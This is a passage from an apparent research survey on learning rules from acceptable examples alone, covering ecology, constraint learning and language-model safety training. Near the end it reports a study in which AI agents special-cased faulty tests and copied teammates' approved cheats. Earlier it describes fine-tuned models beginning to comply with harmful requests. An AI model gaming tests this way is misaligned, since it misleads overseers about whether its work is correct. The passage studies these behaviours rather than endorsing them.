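The requirement that effects add up fails if the shop forbids only large refunds without a receipt, because the effect of the amount then depends on the receipt. Adding a term for the combination would help the model rank refunds but would weaken the restriction that fixes the base rate. Sang and colleagues also assume that labelling is random, but acknowledge that this may not hold for species records from easily accessible places.

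### Cut-off rules in practice

Many methods set the cut-off without estimating the base rate. Each still depends on an assumption about the unlabelled cases or leaves one of the two kinds of error uncontrolled.

The simplest approach is to accept nearly all the known positives. One text classifier in Bekker and Davis's survey keeps adding to its set of negatives and stops once it rejects more than 5% of the labelled positives. The shop could similarly set its cut-off at the score that 95% of its logged actions exceed. This limits false prohibitions for actions like those in the log, but not false permissions, since any number of forbidden actions might also score above the cut-off.

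Another method is to hide perhaps 100 of the 1,000 logged actions among the background cases as "spies". The developer then trains a classifier that treats the whole background as forbidden, and any background case that scores below all the spies counts as a reliable negative. The method needs plenty of spies, and a single odd one can lower the cut-off. It also assumes that permitted actions missing from the log resemble those in it, so split refunds could again be classed as violations.

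A third rule tries to balance the two errors. *Recall* is the share of permitted cases that the assistant accepts, and under random labelling the developer can estimate it from the log. *Precision*, the share of accepted cases that are really permitted, can't be estimated without the base rate. But the product of the two, divided by the base rate, simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{recall}^2}{\text{share of all cases accepted}},$$

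which contains nothing unknown. The developer picks the cut-off that makes this as large as possible. In the refund example, accepting only requests with a receipt gives a recall of 400 out of 600 and accepts half of all requests, for a score of 0.89. Accepting everything gives a score of 1, so the rule recommends accepting everything. At the lenient shop, 40% of the resulting refunds would be forbidden, and at the strict shop 70% would be. The score is the same at both because dividing by the unknown base rate removed the very information that distinguishes them. The rule may be useful for comparing classifiers, but it is a poor way to decide what an assistant may do.

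Some researchers fix the forbidden share directly. In their maze comparison of October 2026, Zhang and colleagues marked the top 15% of scores as unsafe. A real user would not know the right share, and a wrong choice limits how well the marked region can match the forbidden one. If the forbidden region covered 30% of a maze, or only 7.5%, even a perfect ranking would give an overlap of just 0.5.

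For the robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues put the cut-off at a score of zero, but which cases score above zero depends on how heavily the developer weights each part of the training. They list as a limitation that these weights must be set separately for different environments.

Phillips and Elith recommend supplying a base rate from a small survey or from expert opinion, then rerunning the model with other values to see how much the results change. For the shop, trying 30%, 60% and 75% would show that only the decision about refunds with a receipt depends on the base rate. The owner could then judge 20 randomly chosen requests with a receipt, and would approve about 16 at the lenient shop and about 8 at the strict one. If the developer took 13 or more approvals to mean that the shop was lenient, that conclusion would be wrong about 3% of the time at the lenient shop and 2% at the strict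 one. The owner would have to see each whole case, including the condition of the goods, because the log's columns leave out the detail that separates permitted refunds from forbidden ones.

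## Using learned prohibitions in unfamiliar environments

The owner's 20 verdicts can set a cut-off for the requests that one branch receives. Suppose the shop then moves its refund assistant to the online store. Customers there may ask for larger refunds than any in the branch's log. They may also combine familiar values in new ways, such as asking for a $200 refund five weeks after the purchase, when the branch refunded expensive items only in the first few days. The online store may also forbid requests that the branch permits, such as refunds on sale items.

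The first two changes require *extrapolation*, which means predicting for conditions outside the range or combinations found in the data. Ecologists can measure both by comparing the new conditions with the old ones. A change in the rules can leave the conditions unchanged, so this comparison can't detect it.

### Values outside the observed range

Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, introduced a score for how familiar a place's conditions are, and called the resulting map a multivariate environmental similarity surface. *Calculate Multivariate Environmental Similarity*, the documentation for a function that computes it, gives the formula. For one variable, let $p$ be the new value, let $f$ be the percentage of training cases with a value of $p$ or less, and let $\min$ and $\max$ be the ends of the training range. The score is

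$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{p-\min}{\max-\min}\times 100 & \text{if } f=0\\[2mm] 2f & \text{if } 0<f\le 50\\[1mm] 2(100-f) & \text{if } 50<f<100\\[1mm] \dfrac{\max-p}{\max-\min}\times 100 & \text{if } f=100. \end{cases}$$

A value in the middle of the training data scores 100, values near the edges score close to zero, and values outside the range score below zero. If logged refunds run from $10 to $210, a request for $510 scores $(210-510)/200 \times 100 = -150$, because it exceeds the largest logged refund by 1.5 times the width of the range.

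The overall score of a case is its lowest score on any variable. If 40% of the logged refunds came within ten days of purchase, a request on day ten scores 80 for timing, but the $510 amount still brings its overall score down to −150. Elith and colleagues also map which variable has the lowest score. Doing the same for this request would show a manager that the amount was unusual.

A single outlier can hide a large gap in the data. If one of 400 logged refunds had been for $2,010 and all the others for $210 or less, the $510 request would be inside the range and would score 0.5.

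The model still produces a prediction for the $510 request whatever the similarity score, and that prediction depends on a setting. Cobos and colleagues (2019) describe a modelling package with three options: free extrapolation, extrapolation with clamping, and no extrapolation. *Clamping* holds the prediction constant beyond the edge of the data. Suppose the shop's model has the log odds that a refund is permitted falling in a straight line from 3 at $10 to 1 at $210, and the assistant acts when the probability is above 50%.

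| Setting | What the model does above $210 | Probability for $510 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free extrapolation | Continues the line | 12% | Refuse |
| Clamping | Keeps the value from $210 | 73% | Refund |
| No extrapolation | Sets the probability to zero | 0% | Refuse |

With clamping, a refund of $50,000 also gets 73%. A developer who turns clamping on therefore permits every large refund by default, perhaps without noticing. This will usually happen with positive-only data, because the largest logged refund is a permitted one. A model that fits its log well will tend to permit refunds near that size, and clamping applies the same prediction to all larger ones.

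Elith and colleagues suggest clamping to stop a fitted curve from extending in an unrealistic direction. Extrapolating without clamping isn't reliably stricter. If staff had logged more large refunds than small ones, the curve might slope upwards, and the model would rate a $50,000 refund as almost certainly allowed.

### A model that works today and fails in a warmer climate

Elith and colleagues studied extrapolation with the cane toad, which has spread across Australia since it was introduced in 1935. They trained 24 models on 1,183 sightings and eight climate variables, then made predictions for the present climate and one 2.8 to 5.4°C warmer. Predictions for a future climate can't yet be checked against sightings, so they compared the results with a separate model based on the toad's physiology, such as the temperatures it needs to move and the ponds its larvae need. This is a comparison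 between models, but the physiological one used no sightings and had predicted the toad's known range well.

Two versions of Maxent trained on the same data show that a good present-day result can be misleading. One used the standard settings, and the other was restricted to smoother curves.

| | Standard Maxent | Smoother Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on present-day data held back from training | 0.82 | 0.79 |
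| Correlation with the physiological model, present climate | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Correlation with the physiological model, warmer climate | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The standard version did slightly better on the held-back data and much worse in the warmer climate. Across all 24 models, the correlation between AUC on present-day data and agreement with the physiological model in the warmer climate was between −0.2 and 0.3, depending on how Elith and colleagues measured agreement.

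They traced the failure to a lack of recorded sightings in the hot, humid far north, where local knowledge suggested that toads lived. Background points from the area made it look as if people had searched there and found none. The flexible models, unlike the smoother ones, learned that high temperatures are bad for toads. This did little damage to the present-day map but ruled out much of the north once the whole country got hotter.

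The same thing could happen if the branch's log were missing a few large refunds because managers issued them on another terminal. A flexible model would learn that permission drops off near $200. That would affect few requests at the branch but many at an online furniture store. Smoothing also has a drawback. Elith and colleagues point out that a curve that stays level at high temperatures implies that toads can survive any amount of heat.

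### New combinations of familiar values

The similarity surface scores each variable separately, so a $200 refund after five weeks can look ordinary if the log contains other $200 refunds and other refunds after five weeks. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, developed a tool that also detects unfamiliar combinations. It uses the *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

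where $x$ lists the new values, $\mu$ lists the averages in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is a table of how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. Dividing by $\Sigma$, in effect, makes a departure count for more when it goes against the usual pattern.

Suppose the refund amount and the days since purchase have a correlation of −0.8 in the log, because staff mostly refund expensive items early. A request that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in amount and 1.5 below average in days fits this pattern and has a distance of 1.6. A request that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 4.7. Without the correlation, both distances would be 2.1.

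Unfamiliar combinations of familiar values can be very common. Mesgaran and colleagues applied their tool to *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub that people have introduced to many other countries. They found 10,785 points around the world where every climate variable was within the range of the training data. At 6,617 of these (61%), the combination of values was unfamiliar, which checking each variable's range separately would have missed.

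The Mahalanobis distance can also miss unfamiliar cases because it measures from the average. If half of the logged refunds are for around $20 and the other half for around $200, a $110 refund has a distance of about zero, although staff never issued one like it. The distance to the nearest logged refund would show that it is unfamiliar.

New combinations matter most when the recorded variables stand in for an unrecorded one. Elith and colleagues warn that a set of climate variables may together represent an unmeasured factor quite well in one region and badly in another, where the correlations differ. At the branch, items returned in the first week might nearly always be undamaged, so the model can use the number of days in place of the missing damage column. Online, items can break in the post and come back damaged on day three. The shop still doesn't refund damaged goods, but the relation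 between days and permission has changed, and the recorded columns may look normal.

### Do species keep to the same conditions?

Invasive plants are a natural test of whether the relation between conditions and outcome holds in a new place. Ecologists can compare the climates a plant occupies on its home continent with those it occupies where people have introduced it.

Petitpierre, Kueffer and colleagues (2012), in *Climatic niche shifts are rare among terrestrial plant invaders*, made this comparison for 50 species in Eurasia, North America and Australia, looking only at climates that exist in both the old and the new region. Fewer than 15% of the species had more than 10% of their new distribution outside the climates they occupied at home. *Climatic niche shifts are common in introduced plants* (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion, finding shifts in 65% to 100% of 815 species on five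 continents, depending on the measure.

The definition seems to explain at least part of the disagreement. A plant with 8% of its new distribution in unfamiliar climates counts as stable under a 10% limit but might count as shifted under a stricter one. Petitpierre and colleagues also compared only shared climates, which left out the places where a model would have to extrapolate. Their result is therefore encouraging about familiar conditions in a new place, such as ordinary requests at a new branch of the shop, but it gives no such support for a $510 refund. The larger study also found that species differed unpredictably, so even a reliable average would be a weak basis for trusting a particular model.

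Ecologists distinguish the *fundamental niche*, the conditions that a species could tolerate, from the *realised niche*, the conditions where it actually lives. A plant that leaves its competitors behind may spread into new climates that it could always have tolerated, and a model trained on its home range will wrongly classify them as unsuitable.

The shop's log has the same limitation. If the branch's tills can't put a refund on a gift card but the online system can, an assistant trained at the branch may treat such refunds as forbidden. This kind of mismatch causes false prohibitions, while a real change in the rules can cause either false prohibitions or false permissions.

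### Checking predictions against old bones

Records of where a species lived in the past can test a model over much larger changes in climate. In *Evaluating species distribution model predictions through time against paleozoological records*, Lazagabaster, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested models of the hartebeest, an African antelope, this way. They took its present distribution from three sources: recorded sightings, an official range map, and a map of where it would probably live today without human interference. They combined each source with nine modelling methods and ten sets of pseudo-absences, then projected every model onto eight periods of the last 7,850 years. They checked the resulting 2,160 maps against African sites with dated animal remains.

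| Source of presences | AUC today | AUC in the past | Past hartebeest sites correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings | 0.88 | 0.61 | 49% |
| Official range map | 0.96 | 0.58 | 55% |
| Map without human influence | 0.94 | 0.60 | 65% |

All three sources scored well for the present but not far above guessing for the past. The official map scored best for the present and worst for the past, although the past scores differed only slightly.

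Some of the drop could come from the test data, because a site without hartebeest bones may still have had hartebeest. But the AUC fell further when Lazagabaster and colleagues removed the sites with the fewest recorded species, where missing bones are the weakest evidence of absence. The last column doesn't depend on absences, and two of the three sources still missed nearly half or more of the known sites.

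Hunting probably explains some of these misses. Hartebeest lived along Africa's Mediterranean coast until people hunted them to extinction there in the early 20th century. A model trained on the animal's present range has no examples from that climate and can easily classify it as unsuitable, even though hunting caused the absence. Only the models trained on the map without human influence marked parts of North Africa as suitable today. This advantage is less impressive because the map's makers had used fossils to draw it, and these models were also the worst at predicting absences.

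Simpler methods again performed better. Maxent and a basic regression each found 63% of the past hartebeest sites, while boosted regression, which can fit much more complicated curves, found 46%.

### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's abilities

In AI, methods that infer prohibitions from passed-up rewards have another problem with transfer. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, the constraint these methods learn marks every state from which the expert could no longer avoid failure. If an expert drives a car through a forest without hitting anything, the learned constraint covers the positions of the trees and also states such as heading straight for a tree at high speed from a few metres away. Control engineers call this larger set the *backward reachable tube*.

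Suppose the shop forbids leaving a refund unfinished when the bank's system closes at 5:00, and nobody can cancel a refund after opening it. Each refund takes staff ten minutes. A clerk who opens one at 4:55 hasn't broken the rule yet but certainly will, so staff never open one that late. A learner will forbid having a refund open with less time left than staff would need to finish it. No one could tell from the log that this isn't the shop's actual rule, because staff would behave the same way under either.

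An assistant that finishes a refund in one second could safely open one at 4:59, so the learned rule is a false prohibition for it. The rule also lets a slower assistant, which has to wait half an hour for an outside check, open a refund at 4:45, and a violation is then unavoidable.

The proof relies on a classifier that compares the states visited by a learner with those visited by the expert. Both act with some randomness. The learner starts without any constraint and so has some chance of visiting every state. The expert has some chance of visiting every state except those where failure has become unavoidable. If $\rho(s)$ is how often each visits state $s$, the best classifier gives the state a cost of

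$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

which is infinite exactly where the expert never goes. The weak point is the assumption that the expert's demonstrations cover every safe state. In a real log, many safe states will be missing, and the formula gives them an infinite cost too.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle while random disturbances pushed them off course. One car could adjust its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. They applied Kim and colleagues' method for learning shared constraints to about 200 tasks, then compared the learned constraints with tubes they had calculated from the known obstacle. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from each car resembled that car's tube, with some errors where there were few demonstrations.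 The more agile car's tube was only slightly larger than the obstacle. Researchers often test on agile systems, which may be why many took the learned constraint to be the obstacle itself.

When an agile agent uses a constraint learned from a clumsier one, it avoids states that it could handle safely. When a clumsy agent uses a constraint learned from a more agile one, the result depends on whether it plans ahead. Qadri and colleagues assume that it does, so it treats the learned region like an obstacle and avoids any state from which it would end up inside. The slow assistant would foresee at 4:45 that it was going to run out of time, and wouldn't open the refund. Planning keeps such an agent safe, though it may avoid more than it needs to. An assistant that only checks its next action against the learned rule doesn't have this protection.

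They suggest collecting demonstrations from agents with different abilities, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid. They haven't tested this yet. The shop could try it if its log identified fast and slow clerks. Even the fastest clerk never leaves a refund unfinished at 5:00, so the constraints learned from both groups should forbid it.

### Steering back towards demonstrated states

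*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that makes unfamiliar states less attractive, so that a program that strays from the demonstrations learns to return to them. SafeQIL doesn't try to recover a constraint. It builds on *Q-learning*, in which a program estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

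The method trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. It then replaces the ordinary reward $r$ with a mixture,

$$R = \phi(s)\, r + (1-\phi(s)) \log \phi(s).$$

The logarithm acts as a penalty because it is negative for any probability below 1. For an action with a reward of 1, the mixture is about 0.89 in a state with a 90% probability of coming from the demonstrations, 0.15 at 50%, and −1.97 at 10%.

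For an unfamiliar state, SafeQIL also looks up a similar demonstrated state. It discourages the program from valuing an action in the unfamiliar state more highly than the demonstrator's action in the similar one. This is meant to prevent a very high reward from outweighing the penalty. The program is then less likely to value an untried shortcut above the known method, although it still can.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks. For each task, they recorded 40 demonstrations by people using a keyboard, none of which broke a safety rule. The table compares SafeQIL with the learning algorithm it modifies, soft actor-critic, which had no information about safety. Cost measures safety violations.

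| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 49 | 34 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside boundaries | 392 | 29 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press the right button | 299 | 70 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object to a target | 245 | 57 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced costs by 30% to 92%, but they remained far above the human demonstrators' cost of zero. In the last two tasks, its reward was negative, which means that much of the safety gain came with failure to do the task. An earlier method for inferring constraints did better on the circling task, with a cost of 5 and nearly the same reward.

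Each task had only three training runs, and the results varied a lot. The cost of 70 on the button task has a standard deviation of 73. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the limit on the value of unfamiliar actions, the average cost on the first task fell from 34 to 29, although it varied much more between runs. These results are weak evidence that the limit makes the program safer.

The tests also took place in the environments where people had given the demonstrations. They show what happens when a program enters states that the demonstrators didn't visit, which is easier to handle than a new environment with different rules. SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe in any environment, so an assistant trained this way would tend to avoid the online store's harmless new requests along with its forbidden ones.

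### What a novelty score can do

The similarity surface, the Mahalanobis distance and SafeQIL's classifier all measure how unfamiliar a case is. Their scores can flag a case for review, and the similarity surface also identifies the variable that makes it unusual. But no novelty score can determine whether the case is forbidden. A $510 refund request scores −150 whether the shop caps refunds at $250 or has no cap. An online request to refund a sale item may score as completely ordinary because the branch granted hundreds like it.

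Adding more variables makes the score less likely to miss an important difference, but it also produces more false alarms. With 400 logged refunds, the next refund from the same branch has a 2 in 401 chance of falling outside the logged range on any one continuous measure. With 20 unrelated measures, about 10% of ordinary refunds will fall outside the range on at least one. Dropping variables reduces the number of alarms, but a rule may depend on one of the dropped variables.

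Elith and colleagues suggest masking the parts of a map where conditions are novel, to warn people against relying on the predictions there. A similar mask would mark the shop's requests for which the log is poor evidence of whether they are allowed or forbidden. The shop would still have to decide what the assistant does with those requests.

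## What language models learn from acceptable examples alone

A refund assistant built on a language model learns from much more than the shop's log. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including privacy laws, news about data breaches, and forum posts by cashiers fired for refunding their own cards. The log contains no exports of customer lists, but in some of the pretraining text, writers condemn people for exporting them. *Fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of examples, might then only need to elicit a rule that the model can already state.

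This can work only for rules that people write about. This shop's $200 limit appears in no public text, and a model that has learned how shops usually behave might predict a $100 limit or no limit. For house rules like this one, the model starts with better predictions than a learner with no prior knowledge, but the log is just as ambiguous.

An assistant may be unable to break a rule, for instance because it doesn't know how to export a list. It may also recognise that an export would be a violation, or decline to carry one out. Even for well-known rules, any of these three can be true without the others, and some experiments that seem to disagree have measured different ones.

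### Pretraining with and without harmful text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on the same clean web text, adding enough text from 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They treat 4chan, an anonymous forum, as almost completely toxic. As its share rose, the models got better at detecting toxic text, but they also wrote more of it until the share reached 20%. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

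| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

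The second row is closest to the shop's situation. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced toxicity by 12 points in the model pretrained with 4chan text and by only 2 points in the model pretrained without it. Acceptable examples can therefore lead a model to use a distinction it learned in pretraining. But the two models ended up almost equally toxic. The one with 4chan text was clearly less toxic only when the training also included worse answers for comparison, or when someone steered the model.

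In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for harmful requests. They pretrained models on different mixtures of text, fine-tuned them all on data that included refusals, and then trained them further on school maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals. Afterwards, the model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Keeping only the safest text raised the figure to 43.8%. Adding unsafe text, rewritten to explain its dangers, lowered it to 33.6%. Adding dialogues that refuse harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

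The model trained on only the safest text is the closest of these models to a learner with positive-only data, and it did worst. Maini and colleagues credit the moral essays with the largest gain, but adding them produced the smallest of the three drops. The essays were also added last, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do alone. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that adding synthetic documents to the pretraining mixture improves a model's starting tendencies, with no obvious need to filter the rest.

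Filtering works much better when the aim is to remove a capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their stricter filter dropped 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge, and their other abilities didn't suffer. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text that had been removed.

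O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether a behavior requires precise knowledge. Facts about a pathogen are precise and appear in few documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them. A filtered model can still insult someone or go along with a harmful request, because neither takes precise knowledge. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their tests of models from Maini and colleagues, in which filtering didn't consistently help against further training.

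The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. Similarly, a refund assistant could export the customer list with one command explained in the software's manual. If the developer filtered out all text about data breaches, the assistant could still export the list and might be worse at recognising why it shouldn't.

### Fine-tuning on helpful answers

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured whether models recognise harmful requests separately from whether they decline them. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, most of which had refused nearly all harmful requests, using five ordinary datasets. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. One version of Llama 3.1, trained on 1,600 general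 instructions with helpful answers, began to explain how to plan a bank robbery. The original model declined to do so, as did a version trained on 1,600 maths problems.

To test whether fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of each original model and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. Using activations from the end of the request, the classifier separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Using activations from just before the answer, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The models that refused less often still carried the information that a request was harmful, but a classifier can't show whether a model uses this information.

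The effect depended heavily on the type of data. In the main experiment, training on general instructions weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions, while training on maths and medical questions did so in 3 of 42. One plausible reason is that every request in a collection of general instructions gets a helpful answer, so a model that answers everything fits the data perfectly. A log of completed actions also contains only requests that were carried out. An assistant trained on it might learn to do whatever customers ask, even if it could still explain that an export would breach their privacy.

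The shop can't count on the model to recognize a refund it shouldn't make, either. The requests in this experiment were blatantly harmful, whereas a refund to the wrong card looks much like a refund to the right one.

### Adding refusals

Declining a forbidden request is permitted, so a log can contain refusals even if nobody broke a rule. If a customer asks for another customer's address and the clerk replies that the shop can't share it, the reply is an example of acceptable behavior that also identifies something the shop forbids. A record of a completed refund can't do that.

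Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding safety examples in fine-tuning makes models safer without degrading their performance, but they found that such models may reject harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, investigated which part of a refusal causes this. They took models that had not been trained to follow instructions and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Depending on the version of the training data, the response to a harmful request contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or both. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 then complied with requests from two harmful test sets and two harmless ones. The harmless requests only sounded dangerous, like asking how to blow up a balloon.

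| Content of the safety examples | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Stock phrase and reasons | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Reasons | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase teaches a model to react to superficial cues such as alarming words. They call the versions with reasons alone comparably safe. That is fair for the first harmful set, but on the second, compliance rose from 2% to 6% when they dropped the stock phrase. Whether the large fall in false prohibitions justifies that increase depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

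When the shop's clerks decline a request, they should record what the customer wanted and why the shop doesn't allow it, because an assistant learns very little about where the rule ends from "Sorry, we can't do that."

### Rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones

A developer can also let a model act and then give it feedback. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of positive and negative feedback. They had models attempt 7,500 maths problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. One version of the training only made correct answers more likely, another only made wrong answers less likely, and others did both. The table shows the results for one model on a separate set of problems.

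| Feedback | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with a standard method (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct answers given a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Negative feedback alone did nearly as well as both kinds together. Positive feedback alone improved the model's first attempt but made it repeat itself, so with 256 attempts per problem it solved fewer problems than it had before training. This resembles the loss of breadth in the theory of language generation.

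The mathematics explains why penalties preserve variety. Suppose the model chooses option $y$, which has probability $\pi_y$, and the checker marks it wrong. The training step changes the score of each option in proportion to

$$-\pi_y(1-\pi_y) \ \text{ for } y, \qquad \pi_v\,\pi_y \ \text{ for every other option } v.$$

Suppose an assistant facing a $300 refund pays it at once with probability 0.5, splits it into two payments of $150 with probability 0.4, and passes it to the manager with probability 0.1. If it pays at once and gets a penalty, the score for that option falls by 0.25, while the score for splitting rises by 0.20 and the score for passing it to the manager rises by 0.05. The penalty mostly promotes splitting, which is also a violation, so someone then has to penalise that too.

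Negative feedback therefore depends on the model already tending to produce good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues chose models known for strong reasoning, and say that other model families need study. They also found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on negative feedback alone, but not with the last method in the table.

A developer who trains only on wrong answers still needs labels, because the checker had to mark every answer to find the ones to penalise. A shop has no such checker, and an assistant can't get a penalty for an export until it tries one, even if only in a simulation.

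Some negative examples are much more useful than others. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that during a critical phase of training, one more negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example. Near misses were more useful than random wrong answers, as *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) notes. That paper also describes training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The advantage of near misses matches ecologists' experience with distant pseudo-absences.

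### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, uses results like those of Zhu and colleagues to argue that AI developers should concentrate on learning what people reject. The paper contains no new experiments. It first argues that preferences between two answers depend on who is asking and why, and on how accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities trade off in that situation. It concludes that no finite set of comparisons can fully specify these preferences, so models learn crude substitutes, such as agreeing with the user.

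Cheng argues that prohibitions are different because a factual error or a leaked password is wrong whatever else the answer contains, and someone can check for it without knowing the best answer. Each new prohibition removes some possible answers and never brings any back. After enough prohibitions, a competent model will give an acceptable answer because few bad ones are left. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need to be learned from preferences.

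This is partly right. A labelled violation can correct a learner that permits too much, which no number of permitted examples can do. Some of the shop's rules also fit the description well. For example, anyone can check whether a refund went to the card used for the purchase.

Many other rules depend on context. The shop may give a customer's address to a courier with a parcel for that customer, but not to an ex-partner who phones. Applying "Don't reveal private information" therefore requires judging who is asking and why, and Cheng says the need for such judgments makes preferences hard to specify. Prohibitions can also conflict. The shop might forbid both leaving a refund unfinished at 5:00 and completing a large one without the manager. If the manager has gone home, an assistant with a large refund already open can't obey both rules.

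The claim that enough prohibitions leave only acceptable answers is also true only if the list covers the serious harms, and a list can grow forever without covering them. The shop might ban a thousand kinds of improper refund and never mention exports. A new tool can also add harms that nobody listed. Good pretraining may fill many of these gaps for a system that only writes answers, but an assistant with database access has more ways to cause harm.

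The maths experiments don't test the proposed difference between preferences and prohibitions, because the same program marked answers right and wrong, making the positive labels as discrete and checkable as the negative ones. The results show that penalties can be an effective training signal when both kinds of label are reliable. Testing Cheng's theory would require comparing the two signals on a task where people can easily agree on what is wrong but not on what is best.

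Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning prohibitions from positive and negative demonstrations instead of asking people to list them. Their framework covers rules such as not revealing private data, but their experiment is much simpler. An agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid, receives messages such as "You are in room (2, 1)", and has to reach the far corner without entering a danger zone. Positive demonstrations reach the corner safely, and negative ones enter the zone. From these, the method learns a table of numbers rather than the rule in words that the framework's name suggests. The table gives the probability that each move from each room is a violation.

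Chua and colleagues also used a small language model as the agent. With the learned constraint, it committed no violations but reached the goal in only 20% of runs. With a constraint they wrote by hand, it reached the goal in 90% of runs and averaged 0.08 violations per run. The lack of violations under the learned constraint is a weak result because the agent usually failed its task. Violations also didn't rise when the researchers added a second danger zone halfway through, but they supplied new demonstrations marking that zone, so this doesn't show that the agent could have recognised it unaided.

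### Violations hidden among the demonstrations

Everything so far has assumed that the log contains no violations, or that someone has labelled them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how much an unlabelled or wrongly approved violation can affect a language model. In 17 experiments, AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Every agent had instructions not to write code that special-cased the tests, and to stop and report the problem if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it special-cased the tests anyway.

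Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Under the same written rule, 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

The cheat seems to have spread partly because the label acted as permission and partly because the code showed agents how to do it. When agents were told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, but weren't shown any cheat, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

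A warning from an honest teammate helped much more before the cheat had been approved. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. The experiments didn't change any model's weights, so they show the effect of examples that a model sees while it works. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would have a lasting effect.

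For many of the other learners, the effect of a hidden violation follows from how they work. Suppose three of the shop's 1,000 logged refunds went to the wrong card because a busy manager approved them without checking. Scobee and Sastry's method never forbids anything a demonstration contains, so even one of these refunds would stop it from learning the correct rule.

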